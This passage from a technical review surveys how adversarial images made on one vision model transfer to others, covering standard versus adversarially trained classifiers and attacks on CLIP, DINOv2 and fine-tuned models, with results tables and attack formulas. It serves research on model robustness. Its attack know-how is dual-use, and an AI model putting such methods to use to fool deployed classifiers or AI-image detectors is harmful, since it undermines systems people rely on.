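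| Target (millions of parameters) | Unaltered images | From MobileNetV2 | From EfficientNet-B0 | From ViT-Tiny | From DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large (5.5) | 73.1 | 21.3 | 5.4 | 26.3 | 18.6 |
| DenseNet-201 (20.2) | 74.8 | 27.0 | 15.1 | 34.3 | 8.5 |
| ResNet-152 (60.4) | 72.8 | 28.9 | 16.4 | 34.6 | 17.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 (66.7) | 76.2 | 37.7 | 14.4 | 41.8 | 26.0 |
| ViT-Base (86.6) | 83.8 | 60.4 | 43.9 | 33.9 | 53.1 |
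| ResNetRS-152 (86.8) | 80.6 | 43.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 30.7 |
| NASNet-Large (88.9) | 80.6 | 40.9 | 24.2 | 47.9 | 27.2 |
| EfficientNetV2-L (119.0) | 84.4 | 60.4 | 39.5 | 59.4 | 46.9 |

Adversarial images made on a small network can fool a much larger one from the same family. Images made on DenseNet-121 cut DenseNet-201's accuracy from 74.8% to 8.5%. Images made on EfficientNet-B0 were nearly as effective against EfficientNet-B7, which has almost 13 times as many parameters, and those made on ViT-Tiny cut ViT-Base's accuracy from 83.8% to 33.9%. The B7 result may slightly overstate the attack's strength, because that network's accuracy on ordinary images was only 76.2% in this test. Tan and Le reported 84.3%, possibly because Awad and colleagues used smaller images than the network was designed for.

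The damage varies much more across families. EfficientNetV2-L, a later redesign of EfficientNet, kept between 39% and 60% accuracy depending on the source. It is both the largest and the most accurate target, so either property could explain its resistance. ViT-Base kept 44% to 60% against the three convolutional sources, as earlier comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks would suggest. A model's family name can also be a poor guide to which sources fool it. MobileNetV3-Large was far easier to fool with adversarial images made on EfficientNet-B0 than with those made on MobileNetV2, and Awad and colleagues explain that its design borrows elements from EfficientNet.

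### The best small source is not the smallest

Adversarial images from EfficientNet-B0 left the eight standard targets with an average accuracy of 22.8%, compared with 28.5% for images from DenseNet-121, 40.0% for MobileNetV2 and 40.2% for ViT-Tiny. MobileNetV2, the smallest of the four sources, was one of the two worst, and DenseNet-121, the largest, was second best. EfficientNet-B0 was the best source against every target except DenseNet-201, where DenseNet-121 was better, and ViT-Base, where ViT-Tiny was better.

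Part of this lead arises because two or three of the targets resemble EfficientNet-B0. But it also beat DenseNet-121 by 1 point against ResNet-152, 7 points against ResNetRS-152 (a ResNet with an updated design and training recipe) and 3 points against NASNet-Large, none of which is related to any of the sources. With 2,000 images, each accuracy is uncertain by about a point, so the ResNet-152 result is a tie.

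Awad and colleagues suggest that even the standard EfficientNet-B0 uses broader parts of the picture than most standard networks do. Differences in accuracy might also explain why some sources transfer better. Among the adversarially trained versions, Awad and colleagues report higher clean accuracy for EfficientNet-B0 (64.7%) and DenseNet-121 (63.5%) than for ViT-Tiny (59.9%) and MobileNetV2 (58.5%). EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121 are also the best sources against standard targets, which fits the 2018 finding by Wu and colleagues that sources with low error transfer better.

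Awad and colleagues show that small networks can fool large ones, but not whether being small helps. Each source family appears in only one size, so a difference between MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 could come from their size, design or accuracy. The table would look the same even if EfficientNet-B7 were a better source than EfficientNet-B0 against every target. The study also never attacks a small network with a large one, so we can't calculate a direction gap.

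The missing comparisons would not require training new models. The 36 architectures include ResNets and DenseNets in three depths, EfficientNets in seven sizes, and vision transformers from Tiny to Large, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Awad and colleagues have promised to release the models.

### What adversarial training changes

Awad and colleagues used free adversarial training, a faster variant of standard adversarial training. It trains the network on each batch four times in a row, and each time a single backward pass computes the gradients for updating both the weights and the images. The perturbation budget during training was ε = 2, an eighth of the budget in the transfer test.

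Researchers usually call a classifier trained in this way robust. The four combinations of standard and robust models, each averaged over 32 pairs, came out as follows:

| Source | Target | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy on adversarial images (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3 | 32.9 | 45.4 |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3 | 26.6 | 51.7 |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3 | 48.1 | 16.2 |
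| Robust | Robust | 64.3 | 13.2 | 51.2 |

Awad and colleagues stress the 13.2% in the bottom row and conclude that robust models are especially good at attacking one another. That figure is low partly because adversarial training had already lowered the targets' accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points. Images from robust sources lowered the accuracy of standard and robust targets by about the same number of points, although the robust targets lost a larger share of their starting accuracy (80% against 66%).

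The difference between sources is much more reliable. A robust target lost 16 points on images from standard sources and 51 points on images from robust sources. A company that tested its robust classifier only with images from standard sources would badly overestimate the classifier's safety.

Against standard targets, robust sources had an average advantage of 6 points, but standard sources did better when the source and target were closely related. The standard DenseNet-121 lowered the standard DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while the robust DenseNet-121 lowered it only to 12.0%. Standard sources also did better from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 (14.4% versus 22.9%) and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base (33.9% versus 39.5%). They did better in only two of the other 29 pairs, both by less than 1.5 points. Adversarial training seems to remove family-specific features that a standard source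 could have exploited and replace them with features that are useful against a wider range of targets.

### Robust sources against standard targets: a disagreement

Other studies find that robust sources do much worse against standard targets. *RobustBlack* used standard and robust versions of a 101-layer wide ResNet as sources, with ε = 4. Against a standard ResNet-50, the standard source's success rate was 35 points higher than the robust source's, averaged over the attacks. Against robust targets, the robust source's success rate was 6.4 points higher. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which also used ε = 4 on ImageNet, found the same pattern for both kinds of target. Standard targets misclassified 57.4% of the images from standard sources and about 30% to 32% of those from robust ones. Their error rate without an attack was 24.2%.

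One possible reason for the disagreement is the degree of robustness. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, attacked with a single architecture, ResNet-50, and varied only the strength of its adversarial training. They measured the training budget by the length of the change (its ℓ2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1), and used targeted attacks of 300 steps with ε = 16. The targeted success rates for three of their targets, in percent, were:

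| Target | Standard source | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |

Against convolutional targets, the success rate peaked at a budget of about 0.1 and then fell. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had reported a similar peak on CIFAR-10 at about 1/16, with a slight gain for untargeted attacks and a large one for targeted attacks. Against robust targets, however, Springer and colleagues found that success kept rising with the source's robustness.

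Zhang and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. Adversarial training smooths the source's loss surface, so the gradient at one point remains a good guide farther away, which helps transfer. It also makes the source's gradients less similar to those of standard networks, which hurts transfer. The gain from smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity when the training budget is small, but not when it is large. They suspect that similarity falls because adversarial training uses images unlike any natural photograph, so the network learns from a shifted distribution.

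Awad and colleagues' models are only mildly robust compared with the strongest defences. Their robust ResNet-50 kept 13.2% accuracy under a direct 20-step PGD attack with ε = 4, whereas the robust ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack* kept 35.0% under the stronger AutoAttack with the same budget. But they may still be too robust to be near Springer and colleagues' peak. Moving every pixel value by 2 steps out of 255 gives a change of length 3.0 on Springer and colleagues' scale, thirty times the best budget for convolutional targets.

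The attack budget is probably the larger part of the answer. A robust source is trained to resist small changes, so an attack with ε = 4 often fails even on the source, and the images it produces are unlikely to fool other networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that PGD with that budget fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 32.2% of the time, and the resulting images fooled a standard ResNet-50 5.6% of the time. With ε = 16, PGD images from a robust Swin-B (a transformer that computes attention within small windows) fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time. Images from a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard networks only 6.2% of the time.

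### Do robust networks share features?

Awad and colleagues think that robust networks transfer well because they rely on parts of the picture that every classifier needs. Their evidence is a set of integrated-gradients maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a network's decision. On a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that an attack that damages the head and legs should work on any network. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a few pictures, and they didn't measure across many images whether the maps of different networks agree.

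Wang, Zheng and colleagues recorded, for each pixel value, whether raising it would clearly increase a classifier's loss, clearly lower it, or do neither. They then used cosine similarity to compare these maps between standard and robust versions of ResNet-50, ViT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B (a convolutional network with a modernised design). The maps of any two robust networks were similar, even when their architectures differed. Between two standard networks, or between a standard and a robust one, the similarity was near zero. Transfer followed the same pattern. With ε = 4, plain PGD images from one robust network fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average, but images from a standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 even less often, 0.4% of the time.

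That supports the explanation for transfer between robust networks, but it doesn't obviously explain why robust sources should do better against standard targets, whose maps look nothing like theirs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a robust network is sensitive in a few compact regions that also matter to standard networks, while a standard network is sensitive almost everywhere, including places that a robust target ignores. They also warn that untargeted attacks with ε = 16 may succeed just by degrading the image, without exploiting any weakness the two networks share. Awad and colleagues used this protocol and report no random-noise control, so some of their robust sources' advantage may come from image degradation.

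*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared the activations of robust classifiers just before the final layer, using four similarity measures. On ImageNet the activations grew more alike as robustness increased, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet they did not do so consistently. The networks' predictions didn't converge either, and on ordinary photographs more robust networks agreed on the label less often.

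Klabunde and colleagues got a different result with artificial images. They altered a photograph until a network's activations matched those for another photograph, which adds only the features that this network uses. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, other networks agreed more often about such images as robustness rose. Robust networks therefore seem to use more of the same features, even though they combine those features into different answers.

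If robust networks share features, the source's family should matter less than it does among standard networks. Awad and colleagues' results show this among convolutional networks. Images from the robust DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2 left the robust DenseNet-201 with 6.9%, 7.4% and 9.0% accuracy, while images from the standard versions left the standard DenseNet-201 with 8.5%, 15.1% and 27.0%. Part of the narrowing arises because accuracies near zero have little room to differ. Family still mattered between convolutional networks and transformers. Images from the robust ViT-Tiny reduced the robust ViT-Base to 6.9% accuracy but left the seven robust convolutional targets with 15% to 28%, while images from the convolutional sources left those seven with 5% to 13%.

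### More robustness is not always better

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* seems to contradict Awad and colleagues, because it found no dependable link between robustness and transfer across ten robust CIFAR-10 source models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation was between −0.5 and 0.5.

The two studies compare different things. Awad and colleagues compare sources that had adversarial training with sources that had none, while the correlations come entirely from sources that already had some defence. Having a defence can matter even if its strength does not. The CIFAR-10 results fit this reading, with ε = 8 and error rates in percent:

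| Source | Error of standard targets | Error of robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0 | 12.3 |
| Standard | 77.4 | 14.8 |
| Least robust defended model | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Median defended model | 26.8 | 21.3 |
| Most robust defended model | 28.2 | 20.6 |

Images from standard sources raise the robust targets' error by only 2.5 points. Images from any of the three defended sources raise it by 7 to 9 points, though the most robust source does not give the largest increase. With VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also smooths the gradient, the increase is 3.4 points from a standard source and 17.2 from the median defended one.

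The steady rise that Springer and colleagues found against robust targets is harder to reconcile with the lack of correlation. But they varied only the training budget of one ResNet-50, whereas the ten CIFAR-10 sources also differed in architecture, training data and type of defence. Those differences could easily hide a moderate effect of robustness.

### Does a larger robust target resist better?

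Under direct attack, larger robust networks held out slightly better. Awad and colleagues' robust models kept the following accuracy, in percent, against 20 steps of PGD with ε = 4:

| Family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and 152 | 13.2 | 14.1 |
| DenseNet-121 and 201 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 and B7 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base | 7.5 | 13.7 |

The trend has limits. ViT-Large has more than three times the parameters of ViT-Base but kept only 12.6%. The larger networks in the table also classified more unaltered images correctly, which accounts for some of their lead.

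*RobustBlack* looked for the same effect with transferred images and didn't find it. It compared a robust ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and wide ResNet-50 that had all been through the same kind of adversarial training. AutoAttack's direct success rate fell from 50.5% on the smallest to 42.9% on the largest. Attacks that relied only on a source model succeeded between 0.9% and 2.9% of the time, with no consistent order by size. Against four stronger defended networks with 88 to 198 million parameters, the rates were 0.2% to 1.1%. The paper concludes that larger robust models do not guarantee more resistance to transferred images. But these attacks used standard sources at ε = 4, which hardly ever works on robust targets, and the success rates were too close to zero to show an effect of size.

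## Attacks on classifiers built on CLIP, DINOv2 and similar models

The largest target model Awad and colleagues tested had 119 million parameters and was already trained to predict the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Many newer classifiers instead start from a general-purpose image model, often with several hundred million parameters, which a user adapts to the labels the task needs. Google's ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M were an early example.

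If a classifier built on one of these models resists adversarial images made on a small network, the reason could be its size, its training data, or how much its architecture or training objective differs from the small network's. Most published comparisons change several of these factors at once, but a few come close to changing only one.

### From image model to classifier

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lower the image's similarity to the other captions in the batch.

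To get a classifier, the user writes one description per category, such as "this is a photo of a beagle", and encodes it as a vector t_c. For an image x with vector v(x), the classifier then computes

label(x) = the category c with the highest cos( v(x), t_c )

This is zero-shot classification, so called because the user supplies no labelled photographs.

DINOv2 has no text encoder. Meta trained it on 142 million unlabelled images, mainly by having a student network match the output of a teacher network that had processed another view of the same image. To build a classifier, a user freezes DINOv2, computes its vectors for labelled photographs, and trains a small classifier on those vectors. This is called linear probing if the small classifier is a single linear layer. For 1,000 categories and a ViT-Large, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, that layer has about a million weights, compared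 with about 300 million frozen ones.

In both cases a public model does almost all the computation, so an attacker doesn't need to know the labels. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, simply push the image's vector away from where it started:

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) over all changes δ within the budget

Here f is the frozen image encoder. The attack was mainly meant to make a system reject ordinary photographs as unfamiliar, but a classifier that receives the displaced vector will usually give a wrong label too. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy.

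### CLIP models of different sizes

Inkawhich and colleagues collected eight public CLIP models, three from OpenAI and five from LAION, a group that publishes large open sets of captioned images. Six have ViT image encoders and two have ConvNeXts. They made adversarial images on each ViT with ε = 16, 20 steps, momentum and random resizing. With 100 ImageNet categories as the task, the zero-shot accuracies in percent were:

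| Source / target | OpenAI B/32 | OpenAI B/16 | OpenAI L/14 | LAION B/32 | LAION L/14 | LAION H/14 | ConvNeXt-L | ConvNeXt-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 83.0 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 86.2 | 89.2 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 91.1 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 0.5 | 33.1 | 55.2 | 18.4 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI B/16 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 31.7 | 48.1 | 43.4 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| OpenAI L/14 | 56.8 | 41.3 | 3.3 | 62.8 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 60.4 | 64.7 |
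| LAION B/32 | 7.2 | 24.3 | 46.8 | 0.2 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 53.0 | 66.2 |
| LAION L/14 | 35.1 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 36.0 | 1.4 | 18.6 | 35.8 | 45.6 |
| LAION H/14 | 34.1 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 35.9 | 13.2 | 1.3 | 31.1 | 37.3 |

Random noise of the same strength had little effect on the three models tested with it, so image degradation doesn't explain these losses.

LAION's L/14 and H/14 are the best pair for isolating the effect of size, because they share a training objective and patch size but H/14 has about twice the parameters (632 million against 307 million). Adversarial images made on H/14 transfer better to all six other models than those made on L/14, by 0.1 to 8.3 points. H/14 is also harder to attack, since images made on each of the four remaining ViTs fool it less often than they fool L/14. Similarly, ConvNeXt-XXL keeps 4 to 13 points more accuracy than ConvNeXt-L under every attack, though it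 leads by only 2 points on unaltered images.

Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, L/14 is a worse source than the much smaller B/16 against all six other models. The attack was also less effective on L/14 itself, leaving it with 3.3% accuracy compared with 0.4% for B/16, which may partly explain the difference.

The direction gaps split in the same way. Dividing the points lost by the accuracy on unaltered images gives an approximate transfer rate, in percent:

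| Smaller and larger model (millions of parameters) | Large to small | Small to large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION B/32 (86) and L/14 (307) | 58.2 | 55.6 | 2.6 |
| LAION L/14 (307) and H/14 (632) | 85.2 | 79.6 | 5.6 |
| LAION B/32 (86) and H/14 (632) | 58.4 | 48.7 | 9.7 |
| OpenAI B/32 (86) and L/14 (307) | 31.6 | 36.6 | −5.0 |
| OpenAI B/16 (86) and L/14 (307) | 52.6 | 63.6 | −11.0 |

The signs are the same on three other tasks that Inkawhich and colleagues used, with photographs of pets, photographs of food and a set of 20 ImageNet categories. On all three, the gap is positive for LAION's B/32 and H/14 and negative for both OpenAI pairs.

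Which organization trained the source model mattered more than the model's size. The two L/14 models have the same architecture and training objective, but the six other models were 19 to 36 points less accurate on adversarial images made with LAION's L/14 than on those made with OpenAI's. LAION's was the better source even against OpenAI's B/32 and B/16, so shared training data can't be the reason. LAION trained on about two billion captioned images and OpenAI on about 400 million, but the training runs differed in other ways too, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference caused the gap.

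Inkawhich and colleagues remark that H/14 is reliably the best single source, which "may relate to model size". It is the best on average, but against OpenAI's B/32 the best source by far is LAION's B/32, which cuts accuracy to 7.2%, while H/14, with seven times the parameters, cuts it only to 34.1%. Both B/32 models divide an image into 32-pixel patches and have the same width and depth. An attacker who could guess the target's architecture would do better to craft images on a small model with the same architecture than on the largest model available.

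### From CLIP to DINOv2 and back

To test transfer between training methods, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DINOv2 and SWAG, a Meta model that learned to predict the hashtags of photographs. Both targets were ViT-Large models with a linear probe for 37 breeds of cats and dogs. With ε = 16, the probes kept the following accuracy, in percent:

| Source | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | SWAG ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
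| LAION CLIP B/32 and H/14 together | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 3.2 | 14.7 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16 | 70.3 | 10.6 |
| Both CLIPs and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

The eight CLIP models correctly classified 86% to 94% of the unaltered pet photographs. Replacing the linear probe with a classifier that copies the labels of the nearest training photographs changed each result by less than 3 percentage points, so the attacker needs to match the frozen model, not the small classifier on top of it.

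The DINOv2 column separates the effect of distance between source and target from the effect of size, because the target stays the same while the source varies. Adversarial images made on a ViT-Base trained by the same method reduce the accuracy of this 300-million-parameter target to 3.2%, while those made on a ViT-Base from SWAG leave it at 70.3%. However, Meta produced the smaller DINOv2 models by distilling the largest, a ViT-Giant, so DINOv2 B and L both learned to imitate the same network. This makes them more similar than two models that only share a training objective, and makes the DINOv2 series poorly suited to studying the effect of size.

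The kind of source matters much less when SWAG is the target, and all three kinds reduce its accuracy to between 10% and 15%. Images made on DINOv2 B fool SWAG L far more often than images made on SWAG B fool DINOv2 L. Parameter count can't account for this difference, since both sources are ViT-Base and both targets are ViT-Large.

Inkawhich and colleagues have only indirect evidence for the reverse direction, from DINOv2 to CLIP. Adding DINOv2 B to the two CLIP sources lowered the average accuracy of the six other CLIP models from 15.3% to 10.4% on the 100 ImageNet categories, with the biggest drop on ConvNeXt-XXL, from 30.6% to 18.2%. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) measured this direction on its own, in detectors that judge whether a picture is real or AI-generated. Attacks computed on a frozen DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time on a detector built on CLIP and 28% on one built on Swin,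 while DINOv2 strongly resisted attacks computed on the other two. Attacks transferred more often between CLIP and Swin, succeeding about 56% of the time.

### Equal size, different training

A smaller and older experiment holds the architecture fixed and changes the training. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, used DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, which learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels. They attacked two DINO models with 21 and 85 million parameters, a supervised ViT-B/16 of the larger size, and a ResNet-50. The attack was PGD with ε of about 8, on ImageNet classification. Converted from remaining accuracy, the transfer rates from the transformers, in percent, were:

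| Source / target | DINO ViT-S | DINO ViT-B | Supervised ViT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S | – | 84.0 | 48.8 | 32.2 |
| DINO ViT-B | 93.2 | – | 60.8 | 35.9 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 38.7 | 38.6 | – | 21.1 |

The two ViT-B models are the same size but were trained differently, and adversarial images transfer unequally between them. Images made on the DINO version fool the supervised version 60.8% of the time, while images made on the supervised version fool the DINO version 38.6% of the time. Images made on the DINO version also fool ResNet-50 more often than those made on the supervised version, by about 15 percentage points. Rando and colleagues conclude that self-supervision increases transfer between transformers and convolutional networks in both directions. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training objective, because the supervised ViT-B was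 a public version that Google had probably pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) built attacks on the internal features of DINO and of MAE, a model trained to fill in missing image patches. With ε = 16, these attacks fooled networks with strong defences 17% of the time on average, more often than any older attack in the comparison.

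Among the DINO models, the larger one, ViT-B, does better than ViT-S on nearly every measure. The direction gap is 9.2 points, and images made on ViT-B fool both outside models more often than images made on ViT-S. Images from the supervised transformer fool ViT-B and ViT-S about equally often. This agrees with the results for LAION's CLIP models but not OpenAI's.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, compared many more training methods. They took 18 self-supervised transformers with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters and attacked the feature vector, much as Inkawhich and colleagues did, but subtracted the average vector μ first:

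minimise cos( f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ )

Without this step the attack can fail, because some models' vectors all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, so any two of them have a high cosine similarity whatever the images show. They then tested linear ImageNet classifiers on photographs from ten easy categories.

Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. It was likelier between two sizes of a model trained by the same method, but even there it often failed. The images had changed very little, however. Pulfer and colleagues fixed the distortion at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root mean square deviation of 2.55 grey levels. In a further test with one source, iBOT ViT-B, they allowed 6.4 grey levels and compared PGD with SIA, an attack that transforms blocks of the image in different ways before computing each gradient. The accuracies of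 three other ViT-B models, in percent, were:

| Target | Unaltered images | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN | 85.8 | 75.1 | 17.9 |
| MAE | 71.5 | 49.5 | 13.5 |
| DINOv2 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 39.2 |

All four models have about 85 million parameters, so size doesn't explain the differences in their results. DINOv2 resists both attacks best, which would be surprising if the protection came from having a training objective unlike the others', because Meta built DINOv2's objective by combining those of DINO and iBOT. The training data may explain it, since DINOv2 learned from 142 million images and the other three models from ImageNet. But DINOv2 ViT-B also uses smaller patches and learned from a much larger teacher, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

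DINOv2 lost a smaller share of its correct answers than MSN or MAE under both attacks. With PGD, DINOv2 lost 6%, MSN 12% and MAE 31%. With SIA, the stronger attack, DINOv2 lost 57%, MSN 79% and MAE 81%.

This resistance mostly disappears when the attacker has the model itself. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports success rates of 96.5%, 97.9% and 98.1% for attacks on the feature vectors of ViT-B/32, B/16 and L/14 with ε = 2, so the largest model was no safer. In an image search task, Pulfer and colleagues' direct attack cut the score of DINOv2's billion-parameter ViT-Giant from 85.2 to 7.4. The Small, Base and Large versions fell to between 0.6 and 1.6, so the Giant did better, but by too little to be of much use.

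### Ordinary ImageNet classifiers as sources

An attacker with modest means would rather use a ResNet-50 than a 632-million-parameter CLIP. Few studies have tried this against large pretrained models, and those that did used very different attacks. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, provide most of the evidence. They tested universal perturbations, single patterns meant to work on any image, against nine CLIP models with image encoders from about 40 million to more than 4 billion parameters. In the table, their results for zero-shot ImageNet classification stand beside those of Rando and colleagues:

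| Source (millions of parameters) | Target (millions of parameters) | ε | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (26) | DINO ViT-S (21) | 8 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50 (26) | DINO ViT-B (85) | 8 | 12.2 |
| ResNet-50 (26) | Supervised ViT-B (85) | 8 | 6.6 |
| GoogLeNet (7) | Nine CLIP models, universal pattern | 12 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-152 (61) | Nine CLIP models, universal pattern | 12 | 23.6 |
| DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 together | Nine CLIP models, universal pattern | 12 | 30.9 |

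Huang and colleagues took some of these patterns ready-made from other researchers' public code, so the budget may not be exactly 12 in every case.

In the ResNet-50 rows, the larger DINO target is 3 points harder to fool than the smaller one, and the supervised ViT-B is harder to fool than either. At equal size, a difference in training therefore changed the fooling rate more than a fourfold difference in parameters did.

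GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 can be compared as sources against the same targets, since the same method produced both patterns. GoogLeNet, with about a ninth of the parameters, was the better source on ImageNet and on all seven other classification tasks that Huang and colleagues tried. The two networks belong to different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that a small source from 2014 can beat a larger one against targets up to several hundred times the small source's size. In 2016, GoogLeNet had been the weakest source against every ResNet.

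Attacks transferred to the CLIP models almost as well from ordinary classifiers as from another CLIP model. With their own loss and a single CLIP encoder as the source, Huang and colleagues reached a success rate of 31.2% on ImageNet, almost exactly the rate from the three ImageNet classifiers together. Using up to 64 CLIP encoders as sources, a few at each step, raised the rate to 63.4%. Patterns that fooled the CLIP models on about 56% of ImageNet photographs eliminated 97.5% of the models' correct answers on CIFAR-100.

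Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. Springer and colleagues also attacked CLIP with targeted images made on their slightly robust ResNet-50, using ε = 16 and an ordinary cross-entropy loss. CLIP gave the attacker's chosen label for 2.4% of the images, compared with 32% to 79% for eight convolutional ImageNet networks. An ordinary ViT did so for only 8.6%, so much of CLIP's resistance to this source seems to come from its being a transformer. Only the remaining 6 percentage points or so could come from its training or data.

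An attack designed for CLIP had an average success rate of 38% to 40% across nine target models when computed on OpenAI's ViT-B/16, and 18% to 19% when computed on OpenAI's ResNet-101. OpenAI trained both models on the same data with the same objective, and most of the targets are transformers like ViT-B/16, so the difference is mainly due to architecture family. Both source models are also among the nine targets, so each average may include the source's success against itself.

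### Large targets, large datasets and adversarial training

X-Transfer's tests on nine target models can't establish whether size or training data protects a CLIP model, because the largest targets were also trained on more data. The five OpenAI models, up to ViT-L/14 in size, were all trained on OpenAI's original dataset. The three largest targets, ViT-H/14, ViT-bigG/14 and EVA02-E/14, were trained on newer datasets of up to billions of image-text pairs. The ninth target, a SigLIP ViT-B/16, was trained with a different loss as well as different data.

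How often the method chooses each encoder gives a rough ranking of how hard the encoders are to fool. At each step, it picks the encoders on which the current pattern works worst, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Among 64 encoders, most of the ten chosen most often were transformers, including ViT-H/14 models trained on very large datasets. ViT-L/14 was the most common architecture in the collection but appeared only twice in the top ten. Huang and colleagues infer that larger encoders with more training data are harder to fool. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training data.

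They have clearer evidence that an encoder's training data shape the attack. Most of their patterns look vaguely like buildings, but the patterns from four CLIP encoders with extra training on satellite and aerial photographs looked like aerial photographs, whichever images they used to compute them.

Adversarial training can make a CLIP model more resistant to some attacks without making it larger. Huang and colleagues attacked two CLIP encoders, FARE and TeCoA, that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned with a budget of 2. Universal patterns with ε = 12 turned 5.9% of FARE's correct ImageNet answers and 3.0% of TeCoA's into wrong ones, far less than for the ordinary CLIP models. The training protected only against the kind of change it used. A visible patch, which replaces part of the picture and has no budget, still made 99.9% of the correct answers wrong for both encoders.

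Wang, Zheng and colleagues found the same with altered photographs shown to systems that answer questions about images. With ε = 4, images made on ordinary CLIP succeeded 35.0% of the time against a system built on that encoder and at most 0.6% of the time against systems built on three adversarially fine-tuned versions. Transfer among the fine-tuned versions was higher. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar grouping among robust encoders, with images transferring well among those based on CLIP and between AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H, two sizes of one robust transformer. Whether the systems shared a language model made little difference.

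### Models from 2025 and 2026

None of these transfer tests on altered photographs included DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 as a target. X-Transfer includes EVA-02 models among its sources and another EVA-02 model, EVA02-E/14, among its nine targets. The patterns Huang and colleagues computed fooled all nine targets more often than the older attacks did.

The only measurement involving DINOv3 comes from *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026). It uses a different kind of image, made by starting from an almost empty picture and searching for a few pixel changes that make an encoder match it to a chosen target. Images made using a CLIP ViT-B/16 succeeded 93.9% of the time on that model and 0.6% of the time on a DINOv3 ViT-B/16. Images made using the DINOv3 model succeeded 85.5% of the time on DINOv3 and 0.2% of the time on CLIP.

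The nearly blank pictures failed to transfer to DINOv3, but they also failed to transfer between CLIP ViT-B/16 and CLIP ViT-B/32, which have about the same number of parameters. They succeeded 1.1% of the time in one direction and 0.4% in the other. Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise and used gradients from two LAION models, with momentum, resizing and 500 steps. OpenAI's L/14 gave the resulting images the attacker's chosen label 94.0% of the time among 20 ImageNet categories and 77.8% among the pet breeds. Choosing among so few labels is easier, but the contrast suggests that the nearly blank pictures failed to transfer more because the search was fitted to one encoder's peculiarities than because of any strength in the target model.

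## When the attacker has the pretrained model behind the target

Most of the attacks on CLIP and DINOv2 classifiers used a source model trained separately from the target. An attacker may have a better source, the pretrained model from which the target was made. Companies often make an image classifier by downloading a public model and fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train it on their own labelled photographs. The resulting classifier is private, but an attacker who knows which public model it started from can compute adversarial images on that model without seeing the classifier or its training data.

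Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, described an early attack of this kind, PAP, which computes one pattern on the public model and adds it to every image.

In this setting the source and target have the same depth and width, and almost the same number of parameters, because fine-tuning usually replaces only the final layer. Small-to-large and large-to-small transfer therefore can't be compared within a pair. Size varies only between pairs, for example when one pair is a ViT-Small and a model fine-tuned from it, and another is a ViT-Large and a model fine-tuned from it.

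### Moving the tokens

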